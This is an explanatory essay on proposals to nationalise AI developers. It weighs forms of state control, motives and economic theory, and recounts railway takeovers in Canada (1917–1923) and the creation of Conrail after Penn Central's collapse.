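# Nationalising AI developers: how plausible it is, and what happened when railways, electricity and telephones were taken over

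## What nationalisation means and why it is proposed for AI developers

Nationalisation is the transfer of a private company, or a controlling share of it, to a national government. Governments have nationalised coal mines, banks, oil fields and airlines, as well as many of the world's railways, power companies and telephone networks. Some did so after a bankruptcy, others during a war or after an election. The state usually pays the former owners compensation, and the two sides often dispute the amount.

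Since 2025 politicians, scholars and a few AI executives have proposed that the state own part or all of the AI developers, the companies that train large general-purpose AI models. Taimur Baig, chief economist of the bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued in May 2026 that governments should own parts of the industry, much as they own nuclear weapons and central banks. Others propose that the state hold only a few per cent of the shares. The Singaporean columnist Khanna (2026) replied to Baig and Annett in *Who should own AI?* that "nationalise AI" is too blunt a demand to debate until someone says what the state should take and how much of it.

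### From regulation to a government department

"How much" has at least seven answers, which run here from the weakest state involvement to the strongest.

| Form | Who owns the company | Who decides | Who bears losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Private shareholders | Managers, within public rules | Shareholders, then lenders |
| Procurement conditions | Private shareholders | Managers, who accept the government's terms to win its contracts | Shareholders, then lenders |
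| Golden share | Private shareholders, apart from one special share | Managers, but the state can veto named decisions | Shareholders, then lenders |
| Minority stake | Private shareholders and the state, which holds less than half | The board; the state's weight depends on its votes and seats | All shareholders in proportion, the state among them |
| Temporary wartime control | Private shareholders | Officials, until they hand the company back | The state, if it has promised the owners an income; otherwise the owners |
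| Majority ownership | The state, sometimes with private co-owners | A board that the state appoints | Shareholders in proportion on paper, often the taxpayer in practice |
| Government department | The state; no separate company exists | Ministers and officials | The taxpayer |

The regulation row includes measures of varying strength. Public utility regulation is among the strongest. Under it, a company stays private while a regulator sets its prices and its duties to customers. Procurement conditions bind only a company that wants the government's business, so their force depends on how much of its revenue comes from the government.

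The World Bank's *Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*, a handbook for officials who manage such companies, describes a golden share as a set of special rights that a state keeps after privatising a company, so that it can still block certain corporate decisions. It also reports that golden shares are in decline, as European Union courts held them illegal in 2000 and have confirmed that view several times since.

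A company can legally count as state-controlled even if the state holds only a minority of its shares. The *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Anti Corruption and Integrity* (2019), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covers companies in which the state holds most of the voting shares and those in which it holds fewer but the law or the company's own articles guarantee it equivalent control. Under a South Korean act of 2007, a body counts as public if the government owns more than half of its shares, or if it owns 30 per cent and controls the body in practice.

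How an enterprise behaves depends a good deal on whether it is a majority state-owned company or a government department. A state-owned company has its own legal personality, accounts and board. According to the World Bank handbook, the state governs it by appointing directors, voting its shares and monitoring results. In a department, the manager answers to the minister without a board in between.

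The last column of the table is the least dependable. In law, a shareholder in a limited company, including a state, can lose only what it invested. But legislators often exempt state enterprises from bankruptcy law, and managers come to expect that the treasury will cover a deficit. This expectation, which economists call a soft budget constraint, gives managers less reason to limit losses. The public can also end up bearing the losses of privately owned companies. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *After the AI Crash* that during the 2008 financial crisis the US government provided trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and purchases of securities, through more than 20 programmes that Congress created and further measures by the Federal Reserve.

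### How ownership and control come apart

Soft nationalisation means that a government controls what an AI developer does without owning a majority of it. The government can do this through contracts, orders, reviews or minority stakes.

The argument for expecting this in the United States starts from what officials are likely to want. As models become more useful for cyberattacks and weapons design, the government will care much more about who may use them, how well developers guard them and what reaches rival countries than about who profits from office software. Nearly all the controls it would need have precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, so the government could station permanent liaisons in AI labs. Drug companies need approval before they sell a new medicine, and a lab might need a licence before it starts a large training run. Officials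 could also require security clearances for researchers, classify their findings, vet customers or ration chips. Each control can be mild or severe, and a government can introduce them one at a time as events alarm it.

On this view, full nationalisation would add great expense and little further control. Several labs belong to corporations worth more than a trillion dollars each, whose other products now depend on the labs' models. Shareholders would sue. American officials also tend to credit private competition for their country's lead in AI and would hesitate to end it. A complete takeover is therefore a last resort, more plausible for a small company with one very dangerous technique than for Google. In one illustrative scenario, the government buys out a biotechnology start-up in 2035 after its AI makes lethal viruses easy to design. In another, which involves an arms race with China,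 the government takes seats on the big labs' boards without acquiring their shares.

The list of obstacles assumes that officials will weigh the drawbacks of nationalisation as they would for an ordinary industry. A government that believed a lab was about to build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in every field, might not be much deterred by lawsuits or falling share prices. The term "soft nationalisation" also needs a narrower definition. Inspections, licences and public contracts are normal for airlines and drug makers, and nobody calls those industries half nationalised. If every such measure counts, the forecast of soft nationalisation can hardly be wrong. It would be more informative if the term covered only cases in which officials steer the decisions of particular companies.

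Ownership can also come without control. Non-voting shares entitle a government only to dividends. Even a majority owner may fail to direct a company if it has not decided what the company should do. The World Bank handbook criticises laws that require state companies to make a profit and pursue social objectives but provide no money for the social objectives.

### What an AI developer owns and rents

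Most of the proposals concern a handful of American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone businesses, but Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and Meta's lab is part of Meta, so a government that wanted only one of those labs would have to separate it from a much larger corporation. Khanna distinguishes these makers of foundation models from the infrastructure they rely on (chips, power, data centres) and from the thousands of firms that build applications using the models. Khanna finds the case for state ownership strongest for the models and weakest for the applications.

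The assets such a developer owns outright are largely intangible. Its main product is a set of model weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, which fit in a file that anyone with access can copy. It also owns software, data and contracts with customers. It employs its researchers but cannot stop them resigning. The chips that train and run the models are in data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic lease much of that capacity from cloud companies. Ramzanali points out that several of these cloud companies are also among the two developers' largest investors. Five companies (Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) expected to spend about $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI. A state that bought OpenAI would therefore own far fewer buildings and machines than it had the right to use.

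### Four motives for a takeover

Of the motives for nationalisation, rescue after an investment collapse has the most detailed scenario behind it. In such a collapse, AI share values fall steeply and major companies cannot pay their debts. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a research centre at Vanderbilt University, first compares the industry's revenue with what it would need to justify its spending. Analysts at J.P. Morgan expected $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure over five years and estimated that the industry would need revenue of $650 billion a year to justify it; the consultants Bain put the requirement at $2 trillion. In 2025 OpenAI took in $13 billion and Anthropic $4 billion, although by March 2026 both had reported annualised revenue of about $19 billion. If investors lose patience, the damage might stay largely within the technology sector, as it did after 2000. It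 might also spread, as it did in 2008, because AI now supports so much of the stock market and so much opaque debt.

Ramzanali opposes a bailout but argues that if Congress grants relief anyway, it should get something for the public in return, such as shares, and turn stranded data centres into a public cloud. *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, goes further and argues that any bailout should mean nationalisation. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into national laboratories.

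National security is a separate motive, and it applies to a thriving company as much as to a failing one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" to build advanced AI ahead of other countries. The government could create one by nationalising the developers, setting up its own project or partnering with private firms. Barnett and Scher, who work at a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, do not recommend it. They rate the risk of misuse as low, because one central project can impose safeguards and limit the spread of its models, but the risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high.

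Advocates of public ownership often compare AI with nuclear technology, and the journalist Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls it a weapon of mass destruction. Khanna objects that guards can fence off a reactor and inspectors can check an enrichment plant, whereas AI is code and know-how that has already spread to millions of laptops. This is a good objection to locking up AI in general, but a weaker one to guarding the newest models, whose developers still keep the weights private. Khanna concedes some of this, but adds that while state-run labs might build safer models, those models would probably be slower and less capable.

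A third group of proposals responds to the risk of monopoly. A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two or more could, and customers have nowhere else to go if that supplier overcharges them. Baig and Annett worry more about politics than prices. If whole economies come to depend on three or four firms' systems, those firms will gain political power, which public ownership might reduce. It is doubtful that any developer has such a position while several sell competing models and others give away open-weight models, which anyone may download and run.

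Another argument for public ownership is financial. Baig and Annett think the public has earned a dividend, because public funds paid for decades of the research behind today's AI and the models learned from text and images that the public produced. Some in the industry agree, at least in principle. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* quotes OpenAI's call in April 2026 for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Proposed stakes range from the 5 per cent of its shares that OpenAI has suggested for the US government to the half that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public stakes in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, arguing that critics overlook their civic benefits. Adam Thierer, one such critic, observes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject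 Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control, on much the same grounds of safety, jobs and shared wealth.

These motives conflict. The state would benefit from a share of the gains only if AI developers succeed, whereas a rescue would be needed only if they fail. Fierce competition would make a collapse more likely and a monopoly less likely. The motives also call for different rows of the table. The state can collect dividends through non-voting shares, while a security ministry needs authority over the company, whether or not it receives dividends. Anyone who argues for nationalisation on all four grounds needs to explain why a single instrument suits them all.

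### The comparison with railways, electricity and telephones

Much of the debate relies on a comparison with older networks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he foresees intelligence as "a utility like electricity or water". Fortune (2026) compared the plans for public ownership of AI with the 1930s, when only about a tenth of rural Americans had electricity and the federal government intervened through the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, despite resistance from private power companies.

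The legal scholar Sitaraman makes the comparison more exact in *AI as a Public Utility* (2026). Businesses that American law has treated as utilities tend to provide inputs to many other activities, sell services that customers cannot resell, and face weak competition. Competition may be weak because one or a few firms can serve the whole market efficiently, because a service gains value with each new user, or because switching is expensive. Sitaraman says the test was always family resemblance, and that over the years it took in grain elevators, slaughterhouses and even blacksmiths. So if AI does resemble electricity, it belongs to a large and varied group of businesses, most of which, in America, stayed in private hands under a regulator. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) also asked for regulation.

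The full analogy between AI development and railways, electricity and telephones combines three claims, any of which may be false while the others are true. The first is that AI development resembles those networks in the respects that led states to own them. Track and cable, unlike model weights, stay in place and last for decades. The second is that governments took over the networks because investors had put in too much money and lost it, and that AI may be heading the same way. The scale of investment is comparable. By Ramzanali's account, the big cloud companies' spending in 2026 was on course to exceed, as a share of the US economy, every earlier American capital project except the Louisiana Purchase and perhaps the railways at their peak. But the claim is about causes, and it would fail if many crashes led to no takeover and many takeovers involved solvent companies. The third claim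 is about the results of nationalisation, and both supporters and opponents confidently cite history on this point.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Whether a government could and would take over an AI developer is a separate question from how earlier takeovers turned out. Barnett and Scher's list of research the field still needs includes a review of past nationalisations and their relevance to AI.

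Economic theory can identify the conditions under which state ownership should do better than a contract or a regulator, but someone still has to check whether AI developers meet them. Case histories are good evidence of why governments nationalised companies. From dates, debates and company accounts, historians can often tell whether a company was bankrupt when the state took it over and what ministers hoped to achieve, and a few clear counterexamples are enough to disprove a general rule. But historians cannot observe how the same railway would have performed in the same years under its old owners.

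Statistical studies partly fill that gap by comparing many companies. Their results are often hard to interpret because governments do not pick companies at random. If a state takes over failing firms and later sells the promising ones, a simple comparison will make public ownership appear to have caused problems that existed before it. The findings are also averages over utilities, banks and factories, none of which closely resembles a research lab.

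Company accounts and contracts show what a buyer would get and which debts would come with it, though they go out of date quickly in this industry and don't reliably value staff who may leave. Statutes and court rulings settle what a government may do and roughly what it must pay. The best guide to what it will do is conduct, and a treasury buying shares is stronger evidence than a senator introducing a bill, because the purchase commits public money while a bill can be introduced with little effort.

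## What economic theory says about when the state should own

To decide whether the state should own an industry, economists usually ask first what would go wrong under private ownership, and then whether a regulator or a contract could fix it more cheaply than state ownership would. The main arguments for state ownership of railways, power and telephones have been that competitors would waste money on duplicate networks, that contracts would leave out part of what the public needs, and that private lenders would not wait long enough to be repaid. The main argument against it is that a state-owned company has little reason to avoid losses. Each of these arguments rests on assumptions that hold for only some businesses.

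### Natural monopoly

Suppose that wiring a town of 10,000 homes for electricity costs £1 million a year, however many homes take a supply, and that each customer adds £10. One company can serve everybody for £1.1 million, or £110 a home. If two companies each wire the whole town and win half the customers, they spend £2.1 million between them, or £210 a home. The town's supply is a natural monopoly. In symbols, with *C* for cost and the total output *Q* split between two firms as *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, the condition is:

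*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

High fixed costs do not guarantee a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the example of a ping-pong ball factory. Once that factory is running at capacity, a newcomer may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first firm could. Airlines and power stations also have high fixed costs but turned out not to be natural monopolies.

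Where the condition does hold, competition tends not to last. The two power companies would cut their prices until a customer paid little more than £10, neither would recover its million, and the survivor could charge what it liked. Somebody has to restrain the survivor, but the cost condition does not settle whether that should be a regulator or a state owner. The legal scholar McGaughey (2025), in *Is Public Ownership or Privatisation Better?*, favours state ownership wherever would-be competitors cannot obtain the property they need. That covers electricity grids and railway tracks, but not wind farms, which many companies can build. A natural monopoly can also end when a new technology competes with it, as when lorries took freight from the railways and mobile phones gave customers an alternative to landlines.

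An AI model costs a great deal to train but little to run for each extra customer, which is why some economists expected a monopoly. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concluded that the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly and that governments might have to regulate their makers like utilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead of its rivals. Little more than a year later, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), by the same two economists, counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4, several of which were free to download. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The price of language models, adjusted for quality, also fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). Customers' bills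 may not have fallen as far, because AI agents use much more computation per task.

Rival developers still duplicate one another's work, because each trains a model that does much the same things. Goldstein and Salib argue that the cost of this duplication is small for a market of this size. On their rough figures for OpenAI, training a leading model costs $1 billion and answering its users' questions costs $5 billion. Two companies sharing the same customers would therefore spend $7 billion between them, 17 per cent more than the $6 billion one company would spend. In the wired town, the second company raised the total cost by 91 per cent.

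Developers behind the leaders can also catch up cheaply. Goldstein and Salib put the makers of open-weight models about six months behind the leaders, and they cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model in late 2024 for just over $5 million. Neither figure includes the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib observe that if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century, a rival could soon have undercut the first railway.

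Their figures could date quickly. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing for leading models had been growing about threefold a year, and they leave open whether revenue will keep pace. If training came to cost $20 billion while answering questions still cost $5 billion, a second developer would add 80 per cent to the total, and the market would look much more like the town. They also describe a feedback loop in which labs use their own models for programming and research, so the lab with the best model may improve fastest. If that advantage compounded, the other labs would stop catching up.

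For now, AI developers' suppliers look more like monopolists than the developers do. Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, by one estimate, though AMD and Google have been trying to enter the market. The OECD warns that incumbents could become entrenched in hardware and data.

### Quality that no contract can specify

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts from the fact that a government cannot write a contract covering everything it wants. If it could, it would get the same result from a private supplier as from its own staff. The paper's main example is a prison. A contract can specify the number of meals and the hours of training, but it can hardly specify the exact circumstances in which a guard may use force. One company running a detention centre in New Jersey hired guards who had previously guarded goods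 in warehouses, which its contract allowed. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

In their analysis, a prison's manager can spend effort in two ways. Effort *e* produces savings worth *c*(*e*), but the savings lower quality by an amount worth *b*(*e*). Effort *i* produces improvements worth *β*(*i*) after their cost. The contract cannot specify either, and any change to how the prison runs needs the owner's consent.

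A manager who owns the prison can therefore make savings without asking anyone, and keeps the money while the public bears the loss of quality. To profit from an improvement, however, the manager has to persuade the government to pay for it, and the two split the gain evenly. A manager employed by the government needs its consent for both savings and improvements. The employee also has less bargaining power, because the government could hire somebody else and still use part of the idea. The symbol *λ* is the part it could not use, so an irreplaceable employee has a *λ* of 1.

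| | Return on a little more effort to cut costs | Return on a little more effort to improve quality |
|---|---|---|
| To society | *c*′ − *b*′ | *β*′ |
| To a private owner | *c*′ | *β*′/2 |
| To a public manager | *λ*(*c*′ − *b*′)/2 | *λβ*′/2 |

Managers add effort until another pound's worth of effort returns only a pound. The private owner ignores the quality lost through further cost-cutting (*b*′), and so cuts costs too far and also makes too few improvements. The public manager does too little cost-cutting and makes too few improvements.

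If a saving of £100,000 does £95,000 of harm and takes £10,000 of effort to devise, society loses £5,000, but a private owner gains £90,000 and goes ahead. A public manager would receive at most £2,500, so would not bother. If an improvement worth £100,000 takes £30,000 of effort, a private owner receives £50,000 and makes it, but a public manager with a *λ* of one half would receive only £25,000 and would not.

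Private ownership is therefore better when cutting costs does little harm to quality. Public ownership is better when cutting costs does almost as much harm as good, provided that improvements matter little or that public employees have about as much reason to make them as private ones. Hart and colleagues would leave weapons to private firms, because a government can test a weapon against a written specification and because innovation matters a great deal. They would keep maximum-security prisons and foreign policy in public hands.

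McGaughey calls the claim that private contractors always innovate more and spend less "evidence-free", and adds that publicly funded universities produce most cutting-edge innovation. The 1997 paper does offer little evidence, and what it has on the quality of private prisons comes largely from two small reports. But Hart and colleagues claim less than McGaughey suggests, concluding only that private supply is cheaper and that its quality may be higher or lower.

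Passengers notice a late train, and a regulator can fine the operator for it, but passengers cannot see a crack in a rail. *Railways as Patient Capital* (Lewis and Offer, 2021) describes how Railtrack, the private company that took over Britain's tracks in the 1990s, shed its engineers and left maintenance to contractors. In 2000 a rail disintegrated under a train near Hatfield and four people died. The case for public ownership is weaker for electricity and telephones, because customers notice at once when the supply or the line fails.

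With an AI developer, the quality that a contract fails to cover is likely to be safety. Customers can tell whether a model writes good code, but a government cannot list in advance everything dangerous that a new model might do, so a developer in a hurry could shorten its safety tests without breaking a rule. A licence would have the same gaps, since Hart and colleagues point out that any regulation is itself an incomplete contract. They also assume that the harm from cutting costs never exceeds the money saved. Skipping a test that would have caught a catastrophic fault could do harm far greater than the saving, which strengthens the case for public ownership.

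Competition would not help much either. It restrains cost-cutting when buyers can judge quality and switch suppliers, but much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who never bought it. Vipra and Korinek suggest that competition may push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, and that a more concentrated industry might take more account of the risks.

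The analysis of improvements favours private ownership. Nobody can order better safety methods in advance, and a public manager has less reason than a private owner to look for them. A state lab might skip fewer safety tests but also develop fewer useful new ones. This loss would be small if *λ* were close to 1, as it may be in a field with so few leading researchers, though those researchers could also leave for a private rival. When the harm from cost-cutting and the value of innovation are both great, the theory does not rank the two kinds of owner. Better measurement could settle the matter. If outside testers learned to check a model's safety as engineers check a weapon, the government could write safety into a contract and leave the developer in private hands.

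### How long private money can wait

Lewis and Offer explain public ownership by how long lenders are willing to wait for their money back. At an interest rate *r*, yearly interest payments add up to the original loan after 1/*r* years, which is ten years at 10 per cent and fifty years at 2 per cent. A project that takes longer than this to earn back its cost cannot pay for its capital, because the investor could have earned more by lending the money at that rate.

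Suppose that new track costs £100 million and earns £4 million a year after running costs, so it takes 25 years to pay for itself. A company that pays 10 per cent for its capital must recover the outlay within ten years, so it will not build. A government that borrows at 2 per cent has fifty years to recover it, so it can build. Lewis and Offer admit that the rule is rough, since it ignores whatever the track earns after 25 years and values a pound earned years from now the same as a pound today. But it gives the right answer for an asset that lasts more or less for ever, because it is then equivalent to checking whether the yearly return (here 4 per cent) exceeds the interest rate.

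Lewis and Offer conclude that markets suit short projects and that long ones need the state. Private investors may still build a long-lived network if the government protects them with a monopoly, a grant of land or a guaranteed income. The theory therefore predicts public support, though not necessarily public ownership, for railway track, power grids and telephone cables. Train journeys, by contrast, are perishable, and a private operator can sell them on a short contract. Britain in the 1830s and 1840s is difficult for the theory to explain, because private investors built a national rail network without guarantees. Lewis and Offer attribute this to a mania in which people stopped calculating whether the investment made sense. They may well be right, but explaining exceptions this way makes the theory harder to refute.

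Now suppose that a developer spends $1 billion to train a model and replaces it six months later. That pace is not unusual. In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra noted that all four leading labs had released or updated their best model within the previous three months. The model has to earn back its $1 billion within six months whatever the interest rate, so cheaper government borrowing would hardly help. Six months' interest comes to $50 million at 10 per cent a year and $10 million at 2 per cent, a saving equal to 4 per cent of the outlay. For the track, the same fall in the interest rate cuts the income that the project must earn by 80 per cent, from £10 million a year to £2 million. On this theory, a government has little reason to own an AI model.

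The state has more reason to own the buildings and power lines of a data centre, which can outlast many generations of chips. A developer as a whole is harder to classify than any one of its models. Each model may earn money for months while the company loses money for years on its successors, and the investors who cover those losses are waiting for a distant and uncertain return. Lewis and Offer would expect private capital to be bad at funding this, unless AI is in a speculative mania.

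### Who covers the losses

The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who studied state enterprises in socialist economies, introduced the idea of the soft budget constraint. He saw that these enterprises seldom closed, however much money they lost, because the government would give them a subsidy, a cheap loan or a tax concession.

Each rescue can look sensible at the time. Suppose a state power company has spent its whole budget of £100 million on a power station and needs £50 million more to finish it. The station will be worth £70 million if finished and nothing if left half-built. The government does better to pay, since £50 million now buys something worth £70 million, although the country will have spent £150 million on it. Managers who foresee the rescue have little reason to keep to the original budget.

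Hart and colleagues first assume that officials serve the public. They then drop this assumption and find that politicians who want votes keep too many services in public hands, because they can give jobs and high wages to their supporters. Corrupt politicians privatise too much, because they can sell assets cheaply in return for bribes. For a state railway, power company or telephone service, the theory predicts too many staff, low prices before elections and a deficit that the treasury covers.

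An AI developer might be even harder to keep to a budget. Nobody knows what the next leading model ought to cost, so a ministry could not easily tell waste from bad luck, and it would keep paying for fear of falling behind a foreign rival. Politicians might also care less about jobs at the lab than about the answers voters get from its models.

Defenders of public ownership reply that private companies pass their losses to the state too. Lewis and Offer give the example of Britain's privatised railways. The government guaranteed 80 per cent of the income of the companies that leased out trains, and it kept services running whenever an operator failed. After Railtrack, the private company that owned the tracks, collapsed, a not-for-profit company called Network Rail took them over in 2002, and the Treasury underwrote its deficits. British Rail, the state company that ran the railways before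 privatisation, had been the least subsidised railway in Europe, so a treasury can evidently be stricter with its own company than with private ones.

This reply is right up to a point. The budget constraint softens once a service becomes indispensable, whoever owns it, and it would soften for a private AI developer that hospitals, banks and the army had come to depend on. But private shareholders normally lose their money before the taxpayer does, so unlike a state company's managers, they have a reason to watch costs. A government that guarantees the shareholders' income removes that reason and still leaves them the profits.

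### Where the theories disagree about AI

The sharpest disagreement is over rivalry between developers. By the cost condition, several labs that train similar models are wasting money. Goldstein and Salib think this duplication is the only way to find out which research ideas work, because even leading experts disagree about what to try next. They would leave the industry alone for now even if it turned out to be a natural monopoly, since a regulator or state owner would have to choose among those ideas in advance. The theory of incomplete contracts implies that rivalry is good for whatever customers can judge but may be bad for everybody else's safety. A government that cares mostly about prices and progress should therefore want many developers, while one that fears a catastrophe may prefer a few under close control.

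The theories also support public ownership of different assets. The argument from patient capital favours public data centres and power lines, while the concern about monopoly applies first to chip makers. Only the argument from incomplete contracts supports owning the lab itself, where managers decide how long to test a model before releasing it.

If training costs rose steeply and revenue did not keep up, fewer developers could survive, and each would need longer to earn back its outlay. Both the monopoly argument and the patience argument would then favour a larger role for the state. But the soft budget constraint would also be at its worst, because the government would be paying for the most expensive training runs with almost no competitors left for comparison. While training remains cheap relative to the market, the economic case for owning a developer rather than regulating it rests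 mainly on the kinds of safety that outsiders cannot yet check.

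## Railways: takeovers after bankruptcy, war and political decision

Governments have nationalised railways often enough, and for varied enough reasons, to test the claim that states took over networks because investors had lost their money in them. Bogart (2008), in *Nationalizations and the Development of Transport Systems*, counts more than 50,000 miles of line that states took over from private companies between 1860 and 1910, about a tenth of all the line built by 1910. Some states were rescuing bankrupt companies, while others wanted to move troops or collect the railways' profits.

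### Canada, 1917–1923

At the start of the twentieth century Canada had one railway to the Pacific, the Canadian Pacific, and by 1915 it had three. Two contractors, William Mackenzie and Donald Mann, had built the Canadian Northern. The Grand Trunk, an old railway in eastern Canada with mostly British shareholders, had built the Grand Trunk Pacific through a subsidiary. Both new companies had borrowed heavily, with federal and provincial governments guaranteeing much of the debt, and were counting on settlers for traffic.

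The London bond market weakened in 1913. War came the next year, immigration fell, and the expected traffic did not develop, according to Statistics Canada's official yearbook. Figures from 1917 show that the Canadian Pacific took in about $9,600 a year per mile of line, and the two newer railways about $3,600. The Grand Trunk Pacific could not cover its running costs. The Canadian Northern could, but it was unable to borrow the money to finish and equip its lines.

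An insolvent North American railway normally went into receivership. A court appointed someone to run it, and the trains kept going while the creditors rearranged its debts. Canadian Rail (2020), a railway history magazine, points out that most of the American lines to the Pacific had been through this. But Robert Borden, the Canadian prime minister, feared that a receivership would harm the Canadian Bank of Commerce, which had lent the Canadian Northern far more than it could afford to lose. In May 1915 he had guaranteed $6 million of the bank's loans to the railway without telling Parliament. Canada was also borrowing to fight a war and needed calm markets, and many people expected the Canadian Pacific to buy the best of the bankrupt lines cheaply and stifle competition.

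A royal commission began work in July 1916, but its three members could not agree. Sir Henry Drayton, who headed Canada's railway regulator, and William Acworth, a British railway economist, recommended in May 1917 that the state take over both new railways and the Grand Trunk. Trustees would run them on what Statistics Canada calls "purely business principles". The third commissioner, the president of an American railway, blamed the war for the companies' troubles and expected them to recover once it ended. A group of New York banks offered to refinance the Canadian Northern in return for more public guarantees, but even many in Borden's own party refused to put more money into a company that Mackenzie and Mann owned. On 1 August the government announced that it would buy the Canadian Northern.

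The government already held $40 million of the railway's shares in return for earlier loans. Drayton and Acworth had called the remaining $60 million worthless because nobody had paid cash for them. An audit then found assets they had missed, and arbitrators valued the shares at $10.8 million, slightly above the $10 million maximum that the sellers had agreed to accept. Mackenzie and Mann received none of the money. They had pledged nearly all their shares as security for loans, including $51 million of shares to the Bank of Commerce, and the money went to the bank, so the purchase rescued the bank as well as the railway. According to Canadian Rail, the government had also paid the bank $25 million towards the railway's loans shortly before the election of December 1917.

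The government was slower to take over the Grand Trunk Pacific, partly because it did not want to upset British investors. It lent the company $19.6 million between 1916 and 1918. Early in 1919, the company wanted to spend the remaining $950,000 or so of its latest loan on interest, but the government insisted that it cover operating losses first. According to Statistics Canada, the company then gave notice that it could not run trains after 10 March. The minister of railways became its receiver at midnight on 9 March.

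The parent company, the Grand Trunk, took in more per mile than the Canadian Pacific, but after running costs it kept only about $2,100 a mile, against the Canadian Pacific's $3,600. It had also guaranteed its subsidiary's debts. Over about ten years it had paid out $36 million in dividends while putting off at least $21 million of maintenance, according to evidence quoted by Lovett (1924) in *Canada and The Grand Trunk*. Lovett was a Montreal lawyer, and his history is partly a case against the British shareholders, who had cheered the western scheme at the meeting that approved it.

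The company turned down a government annuity that would have risen from $2.5 million to $3.6 million a year. Under the agreement that followed in 1919, the state took on the interest on all the railway's debts and the dividends on its safest shares, which it valued at about $62 million. Three arbitrators would decide what the other shares were worth. Sir Walter Cassels, a judge, presided. The company chose William Howard Taft, the former president of the United States, and the government chose Sir Thomas White, who was hardly disinterested, since he had steered the purchase of the Canadian Northern through Parliament as finance minister.

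All three agreed that the shares were worth whatever profit the railway could earn for their holders, now or later, converted into a capital sum. They disagreed about whether the cost of rebuilding the line was evidence of that profit. Taft thought it was, because a new American law told regulators to set railway charges that would give a fair return on the value of the property, and over a third of the Grand Trunk's track was in the United States. The others answered that Canada had no such law, and that a regulator's maximum price does not bring in traffic. After 71 days of hearings, Cassels and White found in September 1921 that the shares had no value. White wrote that without public money the company would already have been in receivership. Taft, dissenting, considered the company solvent, thought it could have paid dividends on these shares within five years, and valued them at $48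 million. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, upheld the majority's method.

The London market had expected the shares to be worth something. The Hawera & Normanby Star's *Canadian Railway* (1921), a cable printed in New Zealand, reported that their total value fell from £4.7 million to £2.4 million in a day. Investors may have been betting on a generous award rather than on the railway's profits. Lenders to the Grand Trunk kept their interest, now at the taxpayer's expense, while holders of its riskier shares lost everything.

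In January 1923 the government merged the Grand Trunk into Canadian National, which was already running the other lines. Lovett put the combined debt a year later at $1.765 billion, several hundred million of it added since the takeovers. Canadian National spent much of the new money on engines, carriages and stations to win customers from the Canadian Pacific, and some on a hotel in Paris that the Canadian Pacific had thought too expensive. Lovett complained that a private company now had to compete with an opponent that could tax it. Canadian National stayed in public hands until 17 November 1995, when the government sold it for $2.2 billion, according to CN (2025). Prices had risen roughly tenfold since 1924, so in real terms the sale raised only a small part of the 1924 debt.

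### Penn Central and Conrail

Railways in the north-eastern United States failed after decades of decline, with no building boom beforehand. In 1969 American railways earned 1 per cent on their net worth, while trucking companies, which used publicly funded roads, earned 14.9 per cent. A federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, controlled most of the railways' prices and made them keep unprofitable branch lines and passenger trains. Guetschow, in *The Creation of Conrail and its Impact on Railroad Regulation*, gives these rules much of the blame. Two old rivals, the Pennsylvania and the New York Central, merged in 1968 to save money, but they managed the merger badly. The combined company, Penn Central, went bankrupt on 21 June 1970 and was the largest company to have failed up to that time.

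Congress dealt with the problem piece by piece. In 1970 it created Amtrak, a public corporation, to take over most intercity passenger trains. At the end of that year it guaranteed emergency loans, because a shutdown would have stranded nearly a quarter of a million commuters. Freight still lost money. Other railways in the region failed too, until bankrupt companies owned more than half its track. No buyer was big enough to take over Penn Central, and the bankruptcy court began to hear proposals for breaking it up and selling it. Then the trustees who ran the railway for the court imposed new working rules, the union went on strike and the trains stopped. In February 1973 President Nixon signed a resolution that ended the strike, and his transport secretary had 45 days to produce a plan for saving the region's railways.

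The resulting law was largely the work of companies that needed the service to continue. Its principal author was the chief lawyer of the Union Pacific, a western railway with a quarter of its business beginning or ending in the Northeast. First National City Bank, which stood to recover a $300 million loan to Penn Central, supplied the financial assumptions. The unions got income guarantees for their members. A competing Senate bill would have had the government own the track and charge railways for using it, but lobbyists for freight customers persuaded the committee's chairman to hold it back. Nixon signed the act in January 1974. On 1 April 1976, nearly six years after the bankruptcy, the federally owned Conrail began running the lines of six failed railways.

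The old owners had to hand over their lines first and dispute the price afterwards. The Supreme Court upheld the act, and in 1980 Penn Central settled for $1.46 billion, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *1980 briefing for President Carter on the proposed Penn Central settlement*.

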